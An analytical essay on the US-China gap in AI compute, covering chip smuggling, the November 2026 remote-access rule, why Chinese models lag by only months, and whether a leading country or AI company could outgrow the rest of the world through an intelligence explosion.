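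The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch considers any detection rate from 10% to 80% plausible, and that alone could change the first estimate eightfold.

A more recent figure roughly matches the median. According to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary on the Megaspeed affair, $10 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips have ended up with Chinese companies and the Chinese military. The Supermicro case involved $2.5 billion for about 141,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly $18,000 each. At that price, $10 billion would buy about 565,000. This figure and the median may cover different periods, so the match could be partly coincidence.

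Smuggling on this scale can keep a country competitive without putting it ahead. The median estimate is about a third of the compute inside China, and about as much as the American developer xAI had at the time. But smugglers often sell in lots of a few hundred or a few thousand chips to many buyers, and Nvidia won't service a cluster of smuggled chips if it breaks down. The trade may also have become harder since November 2026, when the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, an export blacklist.

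### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, US law controlled the sale of chips but not their remote use, so a Chinese company could usually rent chips in Malaysia that it could not import. According to a *Financial Times* report cited in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. That report casts doubt on ChinaTalk's view that distance makes rented chips unsuitable for large training runs. Training needs fast connections mainly between the chips inside a data centre, so the engineers can be far away.

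A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to end this arrangement. BIS (2026) said its purpose was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip exports. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. A data centre that already does so has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that they will be sent on to China.

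The threshold for "significant" is low, at around 760 H100s, and linked data centres count as one. It is set at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's calculations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit calculations per second, or about 15,800 units. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies were renting more than a thousand times the threshold.

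If they lost all of it, the compute available to them would fall from 2.8 million H100-equivalents to 1.8 million, and the American lead would grow from about fivefold to eightfold. They probably wouldn't lose all of it, because the chips are already in place and the main threat to their owners is that they may be unable to buy more. A data-centre company that expects to keep buying from Nvidia has a strong reason to drop its Chinese customers, but one that already has all the chips it needs has less reason to.

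### How wide the gap could become

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, compares two US policies. Under the looser one, the United States lets Chinese companies rent compute from American hyperscalers. Under the stricter one, it enforces the November rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 exports. The table gives the ratio of compute in the United States to all the compute that Chinese companies can use.

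| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Stricter | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Access to American data centres would narrow the gap as much as a successful Chinese chip industry. Loose controls with slow growth in chip production and strict controls with fast growth both lead to a fivefold gap in 2030. But China would be more vulnerable in a crisis if it relied on rented compute, because the United States could cut that off in a day but could not take away chips that China had made. Rhodium thinks an inconsistent policy somewhere between loose and strict controls is most likely.

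China does not catch up by 2030 in any of these scenarios. The better outcomes for China require its chipmakers to grow faster than in Epoch's central estimates.

### Why Chinese models are only months behind

Published estimates are imprecise, but they all suggest that the gap between the best American and Chinese models is short. Brookings researcher Kyle Chan put it at "several months or more" in testimony to Congress in April 2026, and Anthropic put it at "at least several months" in May. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes a Stanford study as finding that China had "nearly erased any U.S. lead". That is probably an overstatement, because Anthropic had by then given its strongest model, Mythos Preview, only to selected partners,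 so a comparison of publicly available models would leave it out.

A fivefold gap in compute might be expected to produce a longer lag. World AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If both countries grow at the same rate g, a country whose rival has R times as much compute is behind by

t = ln R / ln g

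years. With R = 5 and g = 3.3, that is 1.35 years, or 16 months. At the slower rate of 2.5-fold a year that Epoch AI has found for chip sales since 2024, it is 21 months.

*Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, offers a good explanation for the difference. It argues that the compute of a country's largest project matters more than the compute of the whole country. American chips belong to rival companies, which use many of them for things other than AI research. In the scenario of an intelligence explosion that the group published in 2025, China puts 10% of the world's compute into one national project, while the leading American company has 15% to 20%, only 1.5 to 2 times as much. By the formula above, that lead amounts to four to seven months, close to the three to six months in the scenario and to the lag that observers have reported.

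The scenario probably overestimated the compute available to China's national project. It assumed that China would have 15% of the world's compute and put two-thirds of it into the project. If China has 10%, the same fraction would give the project less than 7% of the world's compute, while Google alone now owns about a quarter. Even if Google could use only half of its chips for AI research, it would have almost twice as much as the Chinese project. China has also not pooled its chips, and DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's compute when the AI Futures Project made its estimate.

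Methods also spread from one developer to another. Researchers publish papers and change jobs, and a competitor can learn a lot about a model by using it. Chinese developers also train their models on the outputs of American ones. China can copy a method that works without repeating the many failed experiments the United States may have paid for to find it. This helps a follower stay close behind, but it helps much less with taking the lead.

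Chinese developers have also found ways to get more out of scarce chips. Their models commonly activate only a small part of the network for each piece of text, and store numbers with fewer digits to save memory. American developers use both techniques too, so the savings don't close the gap by themselves.

### China's other advantages

Electricity is the clearest of them. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80% of it solar and wind, and in four years it has built as much capacity as the entire US grid has. American developers, by contrast, increasingly complain that they can't get enough power for new data centres. Cheap power also makes inefficient chips more tolerable. The Horinger data centre uses 170 megawatts to provide 7% of Colossus 2's compute, so matching Colossus 2 with Horinger's chips would take about 2.4 gigawatts. That is less than half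 a percent of the capacity China added in 2025, so finding the chips would be much harder than finding the power.

China's manufacturing strength could matter more as AI moves into the physical world. Chan's testimony describes a robot supply chain that draws on China's electric-car, battery and smartphone industries, and notes that Unitree alone made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chinese officials care more about putting AI to work in factories and hospitals than about reaching human-level AI first. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns Americans against "AI stack myopia", a fixation on the sources of the United States' current lead. That warning is reasonable if a takeoff depends on factories and robots, but less so if the decisive stage takes place inside data centres over a year or two.

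China's chip industry is improving. Nvidia alone had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese designs made up nearly 41% of it in 2025. SMIC and other manufacturers aim to raise their advanced production fivefold within two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has also built a prototype of the extreme ultraviolet machine that China can't buy, though it is probably years from commercial use. Chan thinks that export controls slow China now but may speed up its chip industry later. Anthropic points out in reply that China was already spending heavily on chips before the controls began, but the controls also gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

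China's large supply of researchers is harder to weigh. It might help China somewhat, but not enough to cancel out a fivefold shortage of chips. The AI Futures Project concludes that an advantage of two to four times in talent "barely even registers", because in its model even a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best humans, would speed up progress only 25-fold before the lack of compute held them back. This seems to understate the advantage. If the effect follows a power law, those figures imply an exponent of about 0.47, and two to four times as many researchers would speed up progress by 40% to 90%. The true figure is probably lower, since the model's researchers are better as well as more numerous.

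A later intelligence explosion would help China more than any of these. The AI Futures Project expected the crucial period to fall in 2027 and 2028, when China would still be short of chips. It thought China might make large numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s if enforcement stayed weak, or by the late 2030s if it became strict, and agreed that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion came that late.

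In one of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, the United States tightens its controls and leads by 12 to 24 months. In the other it doesn't, and Chinese models are nearly level. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain commercially from the policies it recommends. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argues against tighter controls, has the opposite interest. A two-year lead is arithmetically possible. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls could give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, which equals two years of growth if compute grows 3.3-fold a year. But by the same reasoning, the current fivefold gap should already put China 16 months behind, and the actual lag is well short of that. A lead of about a year seems more likely than two, unless American developers also get much better at keeping their methods secret.

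A lag of a few months might still be decisive in a fast takeoff. If AI systems sped up research 25-fold, as in the AI Futures Project's model, the leader would make in six months the progress that would take twelve years at today's pace. China could copy some of that progress, and its own AI systems would speed up its research too. But those systems would run on far fewer chips, and the American systems would meanwhile be working on the next generation of AI.

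## Could the leading country outgrow the rest of the world?

The leading country could possibly outgrow the rest of the world, but a lead in AI would not be enough. Economic growth would have to keep speeding up, and the country would need more than half of world output, alone or with allies. The United States has about 26%. The leading country would also have to prevent others from acquiring its inventions.

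Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued in August 2025 that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. If he is right, a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anybody. Davidson left military force out of his argument, including the chance that rivals would attack the leader before it pulled away.

### How a lead widens

In recent history most economies have grown roughly exponentially, and economies that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative sizes. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow by 3% a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

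Davidson expects growth to become superexponential once AI and robots can do all the work that people do. That means the growth rate itself would keep rising. A country today can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With capable robots it could, and those workers would produce still more output. The simplest way to model this is to make the growth rate proportional to the size of the economy, Y:

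dY/dt = kY²

Dividing both sides by Y² and integrating gives 1/Y = 1/Y₀ − kt, where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. Turning that upside down gives the path of output over time:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Output becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(kY₀). No real economy will reach infinite output, so the equation can only describe growth before some limit slows it. But an economy that starts larger reaches any given level of output sooner.

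Suppose two blocs start with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 0.001. They grow at 6% and 4% in the first period, and the larger bloc then pulls away:

| Period | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The smaller bloc takes a little over eight periods to reach 60, where the larger bloc started, and it stays that many periods behind throughout. As growth accelerates, the same delay produces a larger gap in output. Davidson gives the example of a country whose economy is 50% larger than another's. At 3% growth, it is 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large.

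The argument still holds if output can't become infinite by a fixed date. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that every turn of a feedback loop takes time, for instance to train the next AI model. If that time can't shrink towards zero, output can't become infinite by any fixed date, however much each turn adds, but it can still grow faster than exponentially. One equation that Ord considers, dA/dt = A log A, has the solution A₀ raised to the power eᵗ. If the two blocs followed it, the ratio between them would grow from 1.5 to 3 after one unit of time and to 20 after two, so the larger bloc's share would rise from 60% to 75% and then 95%.

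### Why the leader needs more than half

A country that trades can grow from its partners' output as well as its own, so the trading bloc is a better unit for this model than the country. Suppose AI reaches every country at once, and the United States, with 25.7% of world output, faces a single bloc of all other countries. With the same equation and the same k, the American share falls below 2% within 13 periods.

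A bloc with more than half of world output can refuse to trade with the rest of the world and still outgrow it, so it can also insist on trade terms that preserve its lead.

Refusing to trade would slow the larger bloc's own growth, though. In the example above, both blocs would grow at 10% in the first period if they traded freely, instead of 6% and 4%. If their shares then stayed fixed at 60% and 40%, the larger bloc would reach an output of 600 after nine periods, compared with fifteen on its own. Accepting a six-period delay to raise its share from 60% to 86% makes sense only for a government that cares more about dominance than about wealth.

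Davidson notes that the United States and its allies already have more than half of world output. He counts 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for Britain, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia. That adds up to 50.5%, but such a thin majority is much less useful than it sounds. By the equation, a bloc that starts with 60% must grow 16-fold to reach 90% of the total, while one that starts with 50.5% must grow almost 400-fold. Growth might well hit some limit before then, and the bloc would lose its majority if Britain alone left.

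### Britain's rise and the Great Divergence

Davidson uses Britain as a precedent for whether the United States could exceed half of world output by itself. Britain's share rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The American share is 25% and can't rise eightfold, because that would be 200%, so Davidson multiplies the odds instead. A country with 25% of world output has odds of 1:3 against everyone else. Multiplying those odds by eight gives 8:3, which is 8/11 of the total, or about 73%. If China has 20%, its odds rise from 1:4 to 8:4, and its share becomes 67%.

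Multiplying the odds is reasonable, because odds and shares are nearly equal for a country as small as Britain was. The precedent is weaker, because Britain took four centuries. The United States would have to grow by about 27% a year to raise its share from 25% to 73% in ten years while everyone else grew by 3% a year. Even reaching half in that time would take growth of 15% a year.

Britain did not grow quickly either. Broadberry's *British Economic Growth and Development* finds that its output per person grew by only 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, and that it pulled ahead mainly because its economy shrank so rarely. By the late nineteenth century other countries were copying its methods, and by the early twentieth the United States had a higher income per person. Britain's history is at least as good an example of other countries catching up with a leader as of a leader outgrowing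 them.

Historians use the term "Great Divergence" for the gap that opened between industrialising countries and the rest. In the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026), President Trump's economic advisers asked whether AI would bring a second one. They called AI's future impact uncertain and concentrated on what they could already measure, such as investment and adoption. They also argued for the president's policies. According to Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026), they described AI as a chance to raise output significantly in "countries that embrace it".

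In the first Great Divergence, output per person in Britain went from roughly five times that of Mali in 1800 to about 25 times today. The divergence separated a group of industrial countries from the others, but no member of the group outgrew all the rest. New technologies reach poor countries faster than they used to. The economists Comin and Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and found that the internet reached poor countries only about six years after rich ones. They also found a widening gap in how intensively countries use a technology after it arrives. If AI follows the same pattern, it would leave several strong powers and many weak countries, a multipolar but very unequal outcome.

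### Could the leader manage without the others?

No country makes everything it needs. The United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows before it could produce advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. If its economy doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell.

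This reply assumes that every country loses the same share of its output, and the result is very sensitive to that assumption. If the leader lost two-thirds of its output and the rest of the world lost only half, a lead of 60 to 40 would become a tie at 20 each. The leader in AI might well be hit harder than average, because its industry relies on unusually specialised suppliers. An American bloc that included the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea would be much less vulnerable than the United States alone.

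### Copying

Davidson considers technological diffusion, the spread of inventions by trade, copying or theft, the most serious objection. Japan and China both grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing methods. Sometimes a hint is enough for others to reproduce an invention. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar models much easier to build.

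The profit motive would spread technology too. In Davidson's scenario the United States has AI that can do any mental work, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are elsewhere. American AI companies can therefore earn the most by selling their services abroad. Their AI might direct workers in a German factory to build advanced robots, which could then build more robots in Germany. Most of the new industry would end up outside the United States, even though American AI had designed it.

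The US government could ban sales of new technology abroad, but that would make American companies poorer and send their customers to Chinese competitors. Companies have little reason to hold back on their own, because the seller keeps the whole price while the country as a whole bears the loss of a smaller share of future output. A perfectly united country could solve this by charging foreigners extra for what they would learn, but no government has ever shown that much coordination.

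Davidson sees two main ways the leader might make the effort anyway. A small group could seize power and use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy, or the United States and its allies could extend their export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. The second is closer to existing policy, and Davidson thinks it is more likely. He is unsure whether either would stop diffusion for long enough.

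### The risk of a second split

If 100 people each controlled 1% of the world economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone invited to join the first bloc would have reason to worry about being left out of the second, and might prefer that no bloc form at all.

Davidson replies that people do take such risks, for example when they stage coups, and that members might use AI to make binding promises never to split. He finds two other replies more convincing. A shared ideology such as democracy could hold the bloc together, and if the bloc is a single country, its government can prevent a breakaway.

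The reply about governments doesn't help an alliance. The United States would have about half of the output of the American-led bloc described above, so its partners could easily imagine that it would outgrow them next. A common belief in democracy might reassure them, but they would be relying entirely on American politics staying the same during a period of extraordinary change. This objection is stronger than Davidson allows, at least for the kind of bloc he thinks most likely to succeed.

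### Three kinds of intelligence explosion

Who leads, and by how much, may depend on what AI has to improve. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the first, AI writes better AI software for chips that already exist. In the second, it also designs better chips, doing the research that people now do at Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the third, AI and robots also make more chips, which includes mining the materials and building the factories.

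They expect AI to take over software first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies have all the data they need on how their own staff do it. The software feedback loop is also the fastest, since training a new model takes about three months, whereas building a chip factory takes years.

A loop speeds up over time if doubling the research effort more than doubles the results. The table gives their very rough odds that each loop would do so, leaving aside regulation and war. It also gives their estimates of how much each explosion could multiply effective compute (computing capacity adjusted for better software) before reaching physical limits.

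| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth | Countries favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | Months | 50% | 10¹²-fold | United States |
| Software and chip technology | Many months | 75% | 10¹⁸-fold | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Years | 90% | 10²³-fold | Those above, plus China, the Gulf states and many others |

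The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute, so software alone might allow about four more steps of that size.

A software explosion is the most likely of the three to leave one country, or even one company, far ahead, because it would run on existing chips, most of which are in the United States. If AI progress also needs better chips, the countries that supply the machines and materials to make them gain some influence over its pace. If it needs vast numbers of new factories, China's industry and electricity supply become great advantages, and Davidson and colleagues think that authoritarian governments might approve construction faster.

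They thus consider the software explosion, which would concentrate power most, the least likely to accelerate, but it would also come first. In one of their scenarios, a software explosion raises effective compute about a thousandfold and then slows down, after which industry expands gradually. In that case, other countries would have time to catch up.

### Would a lead of months be enough?

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied to Davidson that other countries might have no time to catch up. If AI makes a country's technology advance a hundred times faster than normal, a six-month lead equals fifty years of normal progress. Kokotajlo argued that copying still happens at human speed, so foreign engineers might need months to take a new product apart and learn how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. He concluded that a six-month lead could be enough for China, and perhaps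 even Israel, to outgrow the rest of the world if there was no war or embargo.

Kokotajlo noticed that compute complicates the Israeli example. He supposed that Israel had 5% of the world's compute and the United States had more than ten times as much, then conceded that the United States would probably catch up quickly.

Davidson answered that the followers would have their own AI to help them copy, though he accepted that it might be much worse. He estimated that in a very fast software explosion, being six months behind could be like having a thousandth as many researchers, each thinking a quarter as fast. A German company that relied on Chinese AI might then fail to keep up with American technology. But software can't improve forever. When progress slows, the followers' AI catches up, and the leader keeps its advantage only if it has already built more factories and robots than everybody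 else.

Davidson estimated that factories and robots could double in number about once a year soon after AI became able to do all human work. Suppose the United States starts with 26% of the world's physical capital, matching its share of GDP, and no other country's capital grows. At that rate, its share would rise to 33% in six months. To pass half in that time, it would need to double its capital every four months. A country that started with 1% would need to double its capital every four weeks.

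A six-month lead might therefore be enough for the United States if robots could build more robots several times faster than Davidson first assumed. He later thought this more plausible because the AI designing the robots would be far more capable by the end of a software explosion. The claim about small countries is much harder to believe. Kokotajlo thinks superhuman AI might invent far faster ways of manufacturing, such as microscopic machines that build things atom by atom, but he gave that only between a 5% and a 50% chance of happening within three months.

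### Whether growth will accelerate at all

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much. Typical estimates are 0.1 to 1.5 extra percentage points a year. If only the United States grew faster, and by the full 1.5 points, it would still take about seventy years to reach half of world output.

They are doubtful mainly because some work is hard to automate. If a tenth of the time needed to develop a drug goes on trials that AI can't shorten, AI that did everything else instantly would make the process only ten times faster. People may also keep paying for human teachers and nurses, and laws may require a human signature.

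The evidence for acceleration is better for AI research than for the economy as a whole. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews estimates of r, the number of times research output doubles when research effort doubles once. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, and the central estimates for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after AI took over the research, and nothing else slowed it down, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

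The limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if the experiments needed to develop new methods must grow in step with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear whether they must. Davidson estimated, as reported in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, that a software explosion would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one, and might compress ten. At three years per year, a six-month lead is worth 18 months of progress at the old pace, which is a serious advantage but far less than Kokotajlo's fifty years.

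Faster AI research wouldn't necessarily mean a faster economy, since someone still has to build the factories. In April 2026, Davidson and three co-authors modeled the links between research and the rest of the economy. They found that runaway growth could begin within six years if AI did all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors. The economists' low estimates mostly assume that AI will automate a limited share of tasks, so the two sides disagree largely about how much AI will be able to do. The optimists' forecasts on that question have been more accurate in recent years. Even if they are right again, that is far from showing that an economy could double every few months, and no country has ever come close to growing that fast.

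### When AI might take over AI research

In the second half of 2026, forecasters came to expect advanced AI much sooner. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that three months earlier they had given such a rapid pace less than a 4% chance. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

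Several methods gave them similar dates. Extending recent trends in a straight line pointed to the second half of 2027, and extending AI companies' own reports of productivity gains pointed to mid-2028. Their more detailed model, fitted to METR's estimate, gave February 2027. All of these rely heavily on recent data from one company. Chan and colleagues are a little more cautious. They tentatively extrapolate that AI will be able to carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. They also report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

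*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) gives a slower forecast, but it deserves less weight because it dates from February, before most of that rise.

An early takeoff would have mixed effects on the leader's chances. In 2027 the United States will probably still have far more compute than China, so it would be very well placed for a software explosion. But robots would still be fairly primitive, which would make it harder to turn better AI into more factories before others caught up. Security would also be poor. Lifland and colleagues, who include Kokotajlo, think that if an American company built a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. Leaks may stop once AI does all the research, as Kokotajlo argues, but by then a rival might already have what it needs.

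### Resources in space

Even a country that outgrew the world might not stay ahead. Its growth would eventually slow as its technology approached physical limits, and other countries could then catch up. Davidson's second argument is that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources that nobody owns yet.

Most of the energy available for growth is in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so an economy that captured all of the sun's energy could in principle become a billion times larger, if it didn't run out of materials. Suppose the United States had 90% of world output for a few years and used that time to take 90% of the solar system's usable energy. Even if its rivals later learned everything it knew, they would permanently have only a tenth of the energy.

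If countries claimed space in proportion to their output, the leader's share would stay the same. A country with 60% of world output would increase its share only if arriving first let it take nearly everything, for instance by occupying the best positions around the sun and keeping others away. Davidson doesn't know whether arriving first would make this possible. Other countries would have strong reason to resist if they expected this, though the leader might try to reassure them by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty on Earth.

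*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends that governments start designing property rules for space now, before anyone can take it. They will probably agree more easily while none of them knows which country will lead.

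## Could one company become the only power?

A single company could conceivably become the only power, but a single country is much more likely to. No AI developer's share of the world's compute is close to America's, and two of the leading developers rent most of their chips, partly from competitors. To outgrow everyone else, a company would need to acquire more factories and robots than the rest of the world combined before its rivals caught up or its government stopped it. A small group might find it easier to use AI to take over an existing state.

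### How developers share the compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five large American developers had at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
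| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The effective number of developers among these five is about 4.5 out of a possible five, compared with less than two for states. Some of the estimates are rough, especially those for Google DeepMind and Meta, because Epoch has to guess how the parent companies divide their chips between AI research and other businesses. But even if DeepMind were at the top of its range and the other four at the bottom of theirs, the effective number would still be about 3.6.

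The five together probably used less than half of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, assuming that chips take three months to go from sale to use. The five developers used 6.1 million, or 38%. If the delay were six months, only 12 million would have been in operation, and the five would have used about half. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, to open-weight models, and to systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

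OpenAI, the largest user, had about 11% of the compute in operation, and only about half of that went to research and development. The other half served around a billion users.

Anthropic appears to be catching up with OpenAI in compute spending. In 2025, its bill for rented compute was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's compute and infrastructure costs from July to September 2026 at just under $10 billion, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for the full year. The companies' models are also close. Parekh's *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026) gave them the same score in November.

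### Could two companies take most of it?

OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the industry. Epoch AI works through an example in which two companies start with 20% of the world's compute, roughly what these two had at the end of 2025. They quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, so their share grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

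Their share doubles in about 2.4 years and reaches 84% after five. The result is very sensitive to how fast the world total grows:

| Annual growth in world compute | Time for the two companies to reach 40% | Share after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.5 years | Would reach 100% in 3.4 years |
| 3-fold | 2.4 years | 84% |
| 3.3-fold | 3.6 years | 52% |

The slowest rate is for chip sales since 2024, and the fastest is Emberson's estimate for total compute since 2022. In practice, no two companies could reach 100%, so their growth would have to slow or the whole industry's would have to speed up.

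For now, the two companies can probably afford to keep growing. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI’s most important number* that their combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Hutcheson (2026) thinks in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the first thing to hold back frontier developers.

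Keeping up this pace would be much harder once they had most of the world's chips. Epoch calculates that fourfold growth would then require the whole industry's investment to more than double every year. Investment of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to pass $8 trillion by 2030, more than 6% of today's world output. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

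Some forecasters expect concentration sooner. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028. According to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a Chinese news item, Patel expects them to be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027. He also expects new chips to do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so their half of the new capacity would soon exceed everything built earlier. But taking half of new capacity can only raise their share towards half, so they would have to take more than that to control most of the world's compute.

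If the two companies reached 84% and split it equally, each would have 42%, and neither could overrule the other by compute alone. If everyone else were small, the effective number of developers would be about 2.8. The industry would be much more concentrated than it is today, but less concentrated than the distribution of compute among states.

### Renting from competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic control their compute less securely than these shares suggest, because they own very little of it. Anthropic secured at least 14.8 gigawatts of capacity in the eleven months to September 2026, according to 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛*, a Chinese report on its contracts. Its largest suppliers, Amazon and Google, provide 11 gigawatts between them. Both have invested in Anthropic, but Google also competes with it.

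Anthropic even rents compute from SpaceX, which develops its own models. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and Epoch reports that the deal included all of the Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Either company can cancel with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could take this compute back if it came to believe that Anthropic was about to get far ahead of everyone else. Cancelling would cost SpaceX $15 billion a year in revenue, which might make it hesitate until it was too late.

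Anthropic is trying to depend less on other companies' data centres. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public includes plans for its own data centres. Some of the sites it is developing in Texas and New York with the cloud company Fluidstack began operating in 2026.

Google is in a stronger position because it already owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute. If it gave all 5 million of its H100-equivalents to Google DeepMind, the lab would have nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI. The effective number among the five would fall from 4.5 to about 3, or lower if Google took back the chips that Anthropic rents from it.

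### From a monopoly on AI to a majority of the world's industry

Davidson briefly discusses companies in his Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world. He thinks it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that a company could.

The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might be the first to automate AI research and gain a temporary lead through a burst of better algorithms. It could then buy most of the world's AI chips, because its better algorithms would let it earn more from each chip and attract more investors. It might also lobby for rules that favoured it, or sabotage its rivals with cyberattacks. Once its AI was far better than any other, the company would control nearly all of the world's intellectual labour, adjusted for quality.

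The company would still need factories, machines and robots. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, far too much for any company to buy. The company would instead have to build machines that build more machines. He supposes it acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months before a rival catches up. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to $1 trillion × 2⁹, or $512 trillion, more than everyone else has combined.

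Slower doubling ruins the plan:

| Time for capital to double | Capital after nine months | Time to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 9 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| 4 months | $4.8 trillion | Nearly 3 years |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

Monthly doubling is the weakest step in the calculation. Davidson first estimated one doubling a year and said he would bet against monthly doubling, though he later came to think it more plausible. The calculation also requires mines, power stations and building sites to grow 500-fold in nine months. Even the initial $1 trillion is more than the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend on data centres in a year.

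A company does have one advantage over a country. It can refuse to sell a technology that would help others catch up, whereas a country's many companies would compete to sell it. Copying would therefore be less of a problem for the company than for the United States. But the company would be building its industry on the territory of a government that could see what was happening.

### What a government can do to a company

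A government can seize a company, require licences for its most powerful models, or cut off its chips and electricity. Companies that rent their compute are especially exposed, because officials could pressure a few cloud providers instead of raiding dozens of data centres. Export controls already let the US government decide which foreign companies get advanced chips, though they don't restrict what an American company runs at home.

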